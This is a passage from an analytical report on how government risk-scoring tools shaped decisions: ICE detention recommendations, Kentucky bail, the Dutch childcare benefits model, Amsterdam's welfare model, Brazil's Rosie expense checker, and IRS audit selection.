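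The table shows the recommendations for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain and who had no listed vulnerability or earlier deportation order.

| Danger / flight rating | 2012–13 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low / low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low / medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low / high | Detain, bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
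| Medium / low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium / medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain, no bond |
| Medium / high | Detain, bond | Detain, bond | Detain, no bond |
| High / low | Detain, bond | Detain, bond | Detain, no bond |
| High / medium | Detain, bond | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |
| High / high | Detain, bond | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |

In 2014 ICE also lowered the maximum score for a low danger rating from 4 points to 3, so the man with two traffic offenses was now rated a medium danger. The tool now referred his case to a supervisor, who could detain him without writing a justification. The override rate could therefore fall even if supervisors detained the same people as before.

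Some of the rule changes were lenient. The 2014 rules gave more weight to family ties, and in 2015 ICE stopped counting most traffic offenses, so the tool would again have recommended releasing this man if he had arrived before 2014. But the 2015 rules gave 14 flight points, well above the 9 needed for a high rating, to anyone who had entered without authorization after January 1, 2014, a date taken from the Obama administration's list of enforcement priorities. Ties to the United States could subtract at most 6 points, so even someone in this group with every possible tie was rated a medium flight risk.

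Evans and Koulish object that a government's wish to deport someone is not evidence that the person will flee. They asked ICE for the data behind its choice of factors and weights but received none. Adjusting the tool would have been reasonable if experienced officers were spotting risks that it missed. To know whether they were, ICE would have needed records of who absconded or committed crimes after release, but the documents cite only supervisors' decisions.

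Officers' behavior also shifted with politics. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analyzed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign. As the election approached, the share of recommendations that officers disagreed with rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent, although the rules hadn't changed. Officers disagreed more often when the tool rated someone low-risk.

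### June 5, 2017

On June 5, 2017, about four and a half months after Trump took office, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. The tool could then only recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor. It made referrals two-thirds less often than before and recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, treated the sudden change as a natural experiment, since people arrested just before June 5 should have been much like people arrested just after it. He used regression discontinuity in time to test for a jump in the release rate at that date. A jump would suggest that something happened that day to change the rate, because the rate would have drifted over weeks or months if officers had slowly become stricter under the new president or if ICE had gradually begun arresting different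 people.

Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent, so ICE detained about 50 more people per 1,000 decisions than before.

Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. After the change, the tool recommended detention for many people for whom it would earlier have recommended release or referral. Officers would have had to override it much more often to keep releasing the same people, but they overrode it only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

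Automation bias alone can't explain this, since officers who trusted the algorithm would have followed its release recommendations too. They deferred to it when it recommended the stricter outcome. In a study Hausman cites, criminal court judges leaned the other way, overriding more than half of detention recommendations but only 12 percent of release recommendations. He suggests that ICE officers may behave differently because they answer to supervisors, while judges are independent.

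Releases fell by half after ICE removed a recommendation that officers had usually rejected, but the drop in referrals may have mattered more. A supervisor could release someone in a referred case without overriding a recommendation, and ICE had just eliminated two-thirds of those cases. ICE changed the flight scores at the same time, and Hausman could not measure how much each change contributed.

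### Was it the software or the policy?

Officers may have been responding to a new policy of detaining more people, which they merely learned about through the tool. The sudden drop rules out gradual causes, but not an order that took effect on the same day. Such a policy would also fit the supervisors' behavior, since they may have overruled more releases because they understood what management wanted. Koulish and Calvo's finding that officers changed their behavior before the 2016 election, while the rules stayed the same, fits this explanation too.

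The update probably had an effect of its own because it applied the policy to each case at the moment of decision and made release the choice that needed explaining. Trump's views on immigration were well known long before June, and officers and supervisors could already have detained more people by overriding release recommendations or using their discretion in referred cases. If they had needed only to know what the new government wanted, much of the fall should have come earlier.

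Hausman treats the two explanations as compatible. In his account, ICE decided to detain more people and carried out that decision by changing the software. Whether the cause was an order or a software update makes little difference to a detained person, but it matters for public oversight, because people can read and challenge a published order, while a change to secret scoring rules can go unnoticed for years. He argues that agencies should make such changes openly.

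Other evidence on the 2017 change is weaker. Evans and Koulish cite a Reuters report that the detention rate for people with no criminal history tripled afterward, but ICE was also arresting more low-risk people under Trump, so the before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret. Koulish and Evans (2021) write in *Punishing with Impunity* that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk rating.

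### Same score, new recommendation

At ICE, the scores and the recommendations changed together. Kentucky introduced recommendations without changing the scores, and Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this to separate the effects of the two.

Kentucky court staff scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. They then phoned a judge, who set bail within minutes. Staff could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but not the exact score. On June 8, 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. A judge could override this by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk cases.

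Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released people without money bail in 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk cases. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points compared with high-risk cases. Judges must still have rejected the recommendation in more than half of the low- and moderate-risk cases, so its large influence would not be apparent from the rate of agreement alone.

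She then compared people with scores just below and just above 14, who posed almost the same risk. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Some of that gap came from the word "high" and from differences in felony records. Both existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so the recommendation appeared to add 6.2 points. Of people with a score of 14, 16 percent avoided money bail, so that is an increase of about 40 percent.

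The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To estimate how common that was, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 9.9 points after the law, only 2.0 points larger than before, and the increase was small enough to be chance. This suggests judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After correcting for the remaining cases, she estimates that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 percent for people near the cutoff.

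She also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low-risk, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. This is good evidence that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the information it gave them. The estimate at the cutoff is less certain because it relies on less than three months of data from before the law.

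Kentucky made a political choice to set its cutoff at 14 because it wanted more people released. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. ICE, by contrast, moved its cutoffs in 2014 closer to what its staff were already doing.

### Blame and paperwork

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge personally. Everyone can see the error when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a person kept in jail would have caused no trouble. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with whoever wrote it.

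This could change a decision even when the risk stays the same. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a defendant has a 20 percent chance of committing a crime or missing court if released, and that the judge would then receive 100 units of blame. The expected blame from release is 20 units. Money bail has a 60 percent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, for which the judge would receive 25 units of blame, so the expected blame is 15 units and the judge chooses money bail. If a release recommendation halves the blame for a bad release, the expected blame from release falls to 10 units and the judge chooses release.

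Conversely, when the tool recommends detention, an official who releases the person may take more blame than if there had been no recommendation. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics pointed out that the bail hadn't matched the risk assessment.

Albright's results fit her explanation, but nobody measured how much blame Kentucky judges expected. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it was in a new law, or because overriding it meant giving a reason. They could give that reason in a few words over the phone, so the effort was probably a small part of the effect.

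Under ICE's rules, staff who release someone can face both blame and extra paperwork. After June 2017, detaining someone never counted as an override, so staff didn't have to justify it. Releasing someone usually did count, and had to be justified. This extra work discourages staff from releasing people, since even modest paperwork can change what officers do. Hausman cites research by Mummolo showing that New York police made fewer street stops once they had to document them more fully, and found contraband in a larger share of searches.

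In June 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, reported on how staff were using the tool. According to a summary in HSToday, a trade publication, in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended detaining, or about 3 percent. The inspector general sampled 266 of those releases and found too little justification in 190 of them, or 71 percent. NTD's *Federal Watchdog Outlines Raft of Problems With Immigration Enforcement* describes a record in which the officer wrote only that the person was being released.

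An entry like that takes seconds to write, so the effort can't deter officers much. But it leaves a record that the officer released someone against the tool's advice, which can be used against the officer if that person later commits a crime. The inspector general's figures illustrate this risk by separately counting 328 released people whom the tool had rated a high danger to the public. HSToday reports no figure for people whom ICE detained without good reason.

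The tool had also rated 11,608 of the 11,754 as high flight risks. Koulish and Evans found in earlier data that most high flight-risk ratings were automatic. ICE gave them to people in expedited removal, a fast deportation process without a hearing before a judge, even if they were seeking asylum and had family in the country. If ICE was still doing this, the ratings were weak evidence that any of these people would flee.

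Staff skipped the assessment for 33 percent of the people detained in fiscal year 2023, so in those cases there was no recommendation to override. The Newark and New York offices completed all of their assessments, while Denver completed about a quarter. The office that oversaw the tool had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE had not given the job to anyone else.

ICE agreed to put an office in charge of the tool and write formal rules on when staff must use it and how they must justify overrides. Stricter rules would make releases easier to review, but also harder for officers to order, unless ICE demanded equally good reasons for detention. The inspector general has since closed the recommendation for formal rules, which suggests ICE has issued them. Little public information is available on how ICE has used the tool in 2025 and 2026, or whether the tool can recommend release again.

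## Checking claimed expenses in the Netherlands and Brazil

The Dutch government covers part of the cost of registered childcare for working or studying parents. The benefit covers up to 96 percent of the cost for low-income families and 33.3 percent for high-income families. The tax authority pays it in advance, usually before anyone has checked the claim, and calculates the exact amount later. Families who received too much have to repay the difference.

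In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to choose which claims staff would check before payment. Unlike ICE's software, the model gave each case a score without recommending an outcome. It became notorious after the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, a scandal that led the government to resign in January 2021. The model discriminated against foreigners, but harsh recovery rules and manual searches by staff probably did more harm.

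### A hundred claims a month

The best description of the model is in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, on how the tax authority used applicants' nationality. Analysts trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims. The model compared each new claim with those examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare center. Training produced a scorecard that gave points for each indicator, and the model converted a claim's total into a risk score between 0 and 1.

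Every month the model scored all new claims and changes to existing ones, and staff received the 100 with the highest scores. The tax authority also said that staff in principle checked every claim scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring claims below that. Both statements can be true only if no more than 100 claims a month scored above 0.8. About 583,000 households received the benefit, so very few of them had a claim checked this way in any month.

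One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the scorecard from May 2018, one answer was worth 8 points and the other −1. The head of the benefits division told the regulator that being non-Dutch raised the risk, so the 8 points presumably went to non-Dutch applicants. She added that citizenship alone could not produce a high score, which always required a combination of indicators.

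That is probably true, but a few points can still decide who gets checked when there are only 100 places. In a made-up example, two families differ only in citizenship. Each has 60 points from the other indicators, and the hundredth claim on the list has 65. The Dutch family's total is 59, so its claim goes through, while the non-Dutch family's total is 68, so an employee examines its claim.

The employee did not know why the model had selected a claim. They could check the family's details without contacting anyone, or ask the parents for documents by phone, by letter or at a service desk. These checks could delay payment of the new amount. If the employee approved the claim, the tax authority paid the arrears.

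Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box, and staff could not see why it gave a claim a high score. But the tax authority could have printed the scorecard next to each claim. An employee who saw that the distance to the childcare center had raised the score could have checked the address and stopped there. Because employees weren't given a reason, they had to go through the whole file, which made them more likely to find an unrelated mistake.

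The regulator found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners can receive the benefit if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but none of the indicators measured whether they did. The model treated non-citizens as riskier. In 2017 the tax authority had told the regulator that it did not select claims by nationality, but in April 2019 the head of the benefits division admitted that the authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator later fined the finance minister, who was responsible for the tax authority, 2.75 million euros, according to the trade publication Computable.

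The government's position on this was inconsistent. The state secretary for finance endorsed the regulator's conclusions in July 2020, as she recalled in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Tweede Kamer, 2021). Yet in August 2021 the government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty reasonably rejected this. A model that adds points for everyone without Dutch citizenship sorts people by nationality, even if it does not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

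The tax authority also kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect claims to the training data. If most of these examples came from claims the model had selected, they could have created a feedback loop that kept non-Dutch families high on the list.

### What the model did not cause

Staff who found a mistake had to apply very strict rules. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim all the benefits a family had received and stop future ones. Staff could label parents as fraudsters however small the error. If those parents had to repay more than 3,000 euros, the tax authority automatically assumed they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in installments.

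These rules are hardest on poor families. Suppose two families each spend 8,000 euros on childcare and are late in paying their own share. The low-income family has received 96 percent of the cost, or 7,680 euros, and the high-income family 33.3 percent, or 2,664 euros. Both must repay everything they received. If staff label both as fraudsters, only the low-income family has to repay at once, because its debt is over the 3,000-euro threshold.

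The tax authority chose this threshold only to speed up its decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans. It also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much money as possible. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented.

Some of the discrimination took place outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff investigated all 6,047 applicants who had that nationality. At 100 claims a month, the model would have taken five years to select as many. Staff ran such searches when they suspected organized fraud, because they saw shared nationality or family ties as a possible sign of it. Some called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The tax authority also kept a register of fraud signals, the Fraude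 Signalering Voorziening, which the regulator investigated separately.

At 100 claims a month from January 2013 to July 2020, when the regulator reported, the model would have sent staff about 9,000 claims to check. By the middle of 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Even if every one of those 9,000 checks had ended in a false accusation, they would account for only about a fifth of the total. This is a loose estimate, because staff may have checked more claims in some years and the government had not yet confirmed that all 42,000 parents were victims. Amnesty International also describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

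The choice of which families to check mattered because, under these rules, a family whose claim was checked could lose its benefits over a minor mistake. Suppose one family in ten has made such a mistake, regardless of nationality. If staff check non-Dutch families twice as often as Dutch families, non-Dutch families will lose their benefits twice as often for the same mistakes. A fairer model would have spread the penalties more evenly, but parents would still have had to repay thousands of euros over a missing signature.

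### Testing whether officials trust an algorithm too much

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people defer to algorithms. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written review from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that human consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

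The scores and written reviews always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a good or mixed review, while the teacher with the bad review had a higher score. Participants who dropped the teacher with the 4 therefore followed the score over the review. If people had automation bias, more of them should have done this when they thought the score came from an algorithm.

In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5 percent followed the algorithm and 11.9 percent followed the consultants. The second, with 904 people, also found no significant difference. In the two experiments together, 11.1 percent followed the algorithm and 10.5 percent followed the consultants. Even these figures may overstate people's trust in the score, because some participants probably chose carelessly: 9.0 and 7.2 percent dropped the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor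 the worst review.

The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Some participants saw a Dutch surname for the teacher with the lowest score, while others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered the 792 participants who were of Dutch descent.

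| Source of the score | Dropped the lowest-scoring teacher when she had a Dutch name | Dropped her when she had a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Human consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Both groups combined | 8.6% | 12.3% |

The researchers conclude that people did follow the advice selectively, but the evidence is thin. The combined gap of 3.7 points amounts to about a dozen people, and it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only participants who had read the task properly. Nearly all of the gap came from the group that thought humans had produced the score. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make the bias worse by making prejudice seem objective, but they found no sign of this.

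The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021, weeks after the childcare scandal had brought down the government. The finding about stereotypes did not replicate. Civil servants were less likely to drop the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than the Dutch one. They were also less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not heard of public bodies using algorithms, this difference (6.9 percent against 8.8) was small enough to be chance.

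Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, since a third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public algorithm. But the experiment differed from the original in both its kind of participant and its date, so it cannot show which difference mattered. Civil servants may also have guessed what the researchers were testing, or the original finding may have been a fluke.

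The researchers see the childcare scandal as a real-world case of officials following advice that matched their stereotypes, but their experiments can't establish that. The participants had a written review that contradicted the score, while the tax authority's staff had a flag without a reason. Staff could clear a claim, but the model's scores had already determined whose claims they read. To find out whether staff followed the flags selectively, researchers would have to compare how often they cleared flagged claims with similar errors from Dutch and non-Dutch families.

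### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about such failures and tried to avoid them with Smart Check, a model for welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and choose them with less bias than its caseworkers did. In June 2025 several newsrooms published a joint investigation of the project, which includes *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis.

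Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. It did not use nationality or gender, though some of the facts could stand in for them. Staff could see which facts had led to a flag. According to the city's entry for the tool, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision. The city also wrote instructions and trained staff to guard against automation bias.

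The weak point was the training data. Analysts used past investigations, more than half of which were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only around 7 percent of people. The city also admitted that the label depended partly on an employee's judgment.

Lighthouse Reports obtained figures on how the first version of the model treated different groups. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people.

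| Per 1,000 applicants in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged or not | about 530 | about 403 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

An investigator who sees only the flagged applications could conclude that the model is unfair to Dutch people, because a larger share of the flags against them are wrong. An honest non-Dutch applicant would disagree, because the model flags 44 percent of honest non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent of honest Dutch applicants. Both patterns occur because the share of people worth investigating was higher in the non-Dutch group in these data.

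The city chose a third measure, wrong flags as a share of everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share was 13.7 percent for Dutch applicants and 17.7 percent for non-Dutch applicants. The measure also suits an office with selective labels, because calculating it requires only the results for flagged applications and the total number of applicants. To calculate an honest applicant's risk of being flagged, the city would also have to know how many of the unflagged applications were sound.

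But making a model fairer on one measure can make it less fair on another. Flags against non-Dutch applicants were already wrong less often than flags against Dutch ones, so removing wrong flags against non-Dutch applicants tends to widen that gap. If two groups really differ in how often there is a problem, an imperfect model cannot be equally fair to them on all of these measures at once. A more accurate model can still reduce the number of wrong flags in both groups, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off when it calls it mathematically guaranteed.

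### Removing the bias, and what happened next

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30 percent more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones, though they wrongly investigated women more often than men.

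Analysts responded by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others, and they did the reverse among cases not worth investigating. This weakened the link in the weighted training data between problems and the circumstances typical of non-Western applicants, so those circumstances raised the retrained model's scores less.

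On the test data, the correction made the share of wrong flags almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other biases. The model had already been wrongly flagging full-time parents more often than people without children, and that gap grew after the change.

In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications for about three months. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register.) This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. Investigations increased, but the hit rate was almost the same as under the old process. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city found that the system was still not fair and effective. In late November the city announced that it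 was shelving the pilot.

Lighthouse Reports can explain part of this failure. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but far fewer real applications were, so the scores were too high and too many applicants scored above the cutoff of 0.56. The city could have fixed that by raising the cutoff. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from the people in the training data, or three months may have been too short to measure the gaps between groups accurately. Either way, the equal treatment found in tests on old cases did not reliably predict how the model would treat new applicants.

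During the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. It could have let caseworkers screen a randomly chosen half of the applications instead. The journalists had to rely on the city to run their tests because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

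Stopping was still sensible, and the city could make that decision only because it had measured the results. The register now lists the tool as out of use, but its entry still includes the claim that the tool picks applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally. The wider Dutch debate continues, and in May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

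### Rosie and the Brazilian deputies

In Brazil, people outside the government used software to check politicians' expenses. Members of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, can claim back work costs such as meals, fuel and travel, and the Chamber publishes their claims. In 2016 a crowdfunded project called Operação Serenata de Amor began developing Rosie, an open-source program that looks for suspicious claims in this data.

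Some of Rosie's tests are fixed rules. The program flags a claim if the supplier's tax number is invalid, the company was not legally active on the day of purchase, or the deputy exceeded a monthly limit for that type of expense. Other tests flag outliers, such as receipts from distant cities on the same day or a meal that cost far more than usual. These tests do not need a list of past offenders, so they do not replicate earlier investigators' choices as the Dutch models could.

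As a made-up example of an outlier test, suppose that deputies' bills at a restaurant average 50 reais, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 20 reais. A program that flags bills more than three standard deviations above the average would flag any bill over 110 reais, such as one for 170 reais but not one for 100.

A volunteer would then look at the receipt. If it lists four main courses, the deputy has probably claimed for guests, which the allowance doesn't cover, but a deputy who ordered one expensive steak may not have broken any rule. The test also misses a deputy who regularly claims for a guest but keeps the total under 110 reais. And if many deputies pad their bills at the same restaurant, the average might rise to 80 reais and the standard deviation to 30. That would raise the cutoff to 170 reais, and the program would no longer flag the original bill.

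Volunteers reported doubtful claims to the Chamber, and the project publicized some of Rosie's findings on Twitter. Some deputies paid money back. The number of repayments is weak evidence of how accurate the flags were, because the Chamber could choose not to act on a well-founded report, and a deputy might repay a small legitimate expense to avoid embarrassment.

### When staff have to check a flag

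The Dutch tax authority did not release a claim flagged by its childcare model until an employee had reviewed it, so a flag could delay a family's money even if the employee found nothing wrong. In Amsterdam, too, every flagged application went to an enforcement employee. Employees in both systems could reject a flag, but only after looking at the case. By contrast, Rosie could not hold up a payment or require anyone at the Chamber to open a file.

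Rosie's false alarms were therefore less harmful, at least until someone publicized them, but its correct flags could also have no effect. A parent waiting for childcare money can't ignore a flag, but the people powerful enough to do so may be the ones whose expenses most need checking.

A duty to check also produces better evidence. If staff must examine every flagged claim and record the result, the office can calculate the hit rate and see which groups the model wrongly flags. Amsterdam discovered its reversed bias this way. If officials pursue only the flags they choose, they add a second layer of selective labels, because nobody learns whether the flags they ignored were right. But a duty to check is fair only if an honest mistake has mild consequences. Amsterdam's first test may have been harmless to applicants, because investigators rechecked the applications without acting on them.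 A Dutch parent whose claim reached the tax authority's staff could lose a year's benefits over a signature.

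## Choosing tax returns to audit in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects income tax and also pays benefits through the tax system, so an audit can end in a tax bill or the loss of a benefit. *What are your chances of being audited* (Sahadi) puts the share of filers audited for tax year 2021 at 0.3 percent. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that Americans underpay their taxes by about $440 billion a year.

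### Scores learned from random audits

The IRS has used statistical models to choose returns to audit since the 1970s. Its Discriminant Function, or DIF, estimates how likely an audit is to change a return significantly. It uses a modified form of linear discriminant analysis, which weights each entry on a return so that the totals separate accurate returns from inaccurate ones as well as possible. The IRS keeps the details secret so taxpayers can't tailor their returns to them.

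The IRS trains DIF on randomly selected returns, whereas Amsterdam trained its welfare model on people whom staff had already investigated. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, the IRS groups taxpayers by income and the credits they claim, then picks about 15,000 returns a year at random from those groups. Auditors check these returns almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationally and to train DIF. It does not train DIF on ordinary audits, which it calls operational audits, and this helps protect DIF from a feedback loop.

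Research audits put thousands of people, many of them honest, through unusually thorough checks. They also miss some evasion by people with high incomes, according to earlier research that Black and colleagues cite. If auditors can't find a rich taxpayer's hidden income, a model trained on their findings will treat similar returns as accurate.

### What people review before an audit

In some programs that rank returns by their total errors, an examiner reviews each selected return and decides which issues to pursue. An auditor may then meet the taxpayer.

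Refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax, get much less review. The largest is the earned income tax credit (EITC), for low- and middle-income workers. For 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children, and about 19 percent of taxpayers claimed it. A child generally counts toward the credit only if they live with the claimant for more than half the year. In recent years about 40 percent or more of individual audits were of returns claiming the EITC, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). This focus on the EITC dates from a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement.

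About three quarters of the audited EITC returns for 2014 came from the Dependent Database. This program combines tax returns with other records, such as birth records and state custody decisions, and uses rules and risk scores to select returns without review by a human examiner. The IRS conducted 94 percent of EITC audits by letter, and about two thirds of them before it paid the refund. If the taxpayer doesn't send proof by the deadline, the IRS generally refuses the claim. A family can appeal, but it can lose thousands of dollars with very little human judgment at any stage.

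An unanswered letter is poor evidence that a claim was wrong. Some people don't understand the notice or can't get the documents. If the IRS counts every refused claim as an error found, its hit rate will look better than it is.

A separate filter, the Return Review Program, screens individual returns for signs of fraud. The IRS says the program stopped $88 billion in invalid refunds from 2018 through 2024, according to *Tax Fraud* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That figure covers refunds that were only potentially fraudulent.

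Newer machine learning tools usually leave more of the decision to staff than the Dependent Database does. Most of the tools for compliance and fraud produce a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official then decides whether to go ahead, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### A likely small error or an unlikely large one

Suppose the IRS can audit one of two returns. Return A has a 60 percent chance of a $500 error, and return B has a 10 percent chance of a $10,000 error. Ranking by probability puts A first, while ranking by expected amount puts B first.

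The table also shows the expected results of auditing 100 returns of each kind. The audit costs are rounded averages that Elzayn and colleagues report for EITC returns without and with substantial business income.

| | Return A | Return B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 60% | 10% |
| Size of the error | $500 | $10,000 |
| Expected amount per audit | $300 | $1,000 |
| Errors found in 100 audits | 60 | 10 |
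| Money found in 100 audits | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost per audit | $23 | $370 |
| Expected amount per dollar spent | about $13 | about $2.70 |

Ranking by the money found per dollar spent puts A first again. With $3,700 to spend, the IRS could audit ten returns like B and expect to find $10,000, or 160 like A and expect to find $48,000. But both kinds of audit bring in more than they cost, so a larger budget could pay for both.

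### More accurate models that found less money

Black and colleagues tested this choice on about 72,000 research audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained models on three quarters of the returns, had each model rank the rest, and simulated auditing the top 0.644 percent, the average audit rate in those years. They scaled the results up to the whole country.

Some models predicted the chance of an error above $200, while others predicted the size of the error. Besides linear discriminant analysis, the researchers used random forests, which average many decision trees, and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier mistakes. Both methods are more flexible than linear discriminant analysis.

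| Model | What it predicted | Hit rate | Unpaid tax found per year | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Chance of an error | 87.2% | $6.07 billion | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Chance of an error | 96.5% | $3.05 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Gradient boosting | Chance of an error | 95.8% | $4.05 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Size of the error | 76.7% | $10.22 billion | $0.50 billion |
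| Gradient boosting | Size of the error | 80.0% | $10.20 billion | $0.50 billion |

The audits chosen by the model with the highest hit rate found the least money, and none were of people in the top fifth by income. The model's training treated a $201 error the same as a $20,000 error, and small errors on middle-income returns were probably the easiest to predict with confidence. When the random forest predicted the size of the error instead, its audits found more than three times as much money and shifted toward people with high incomes, but nearly one in four found no significant error.

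The researchers studied vertical equity, the principle that a tax system should take proper account of differences between people, such as income. In the research audits, the share of people who underreported their tax rose with income, and the average error was largest in the top tenth by income. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than almost any other group with incomes up to $1 million. DIF's method, linear discriminant analysis, does not seem to be the cause, since the audits it selected in the simulation generally became more common as income rose.

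Standard fairness corrections did little to improve vertical equity. Black and colleagues tried to make the random forest give people with errors the same chance of an audit at every income level. That cut the unpaid tax found from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion, and the model still audited too few of the highest earners. Predicting the size of the error improved vertical equity more and raised more money.

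Audit costs may explain more of the gap between rich and poor. When the researchers set a budget in dollars and chose the audits that brought in the most per dollar spent, nearly all the audits fell on lower-income taxpayers, even with models that predicted the size of errors. This matches the example, where return A gave more per dollar. The simulation leaves out deterrence, so it can't show which mix of audits would be best overall.

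Budget cuts affected the more expensive audits most. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of examiners who audit by letter fell by 15 percent, while the number who audit in person fell by 25 to 40 percent. The audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8 percent in 2010 to 2.2 percent in 2016.

### Estimating audit rates by race

The IRS doesn't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate it. For each of about 148 million returns for 2014, they used the main filer's first name, surname and census block group (an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people) to calculate the probability that the filer was Black.

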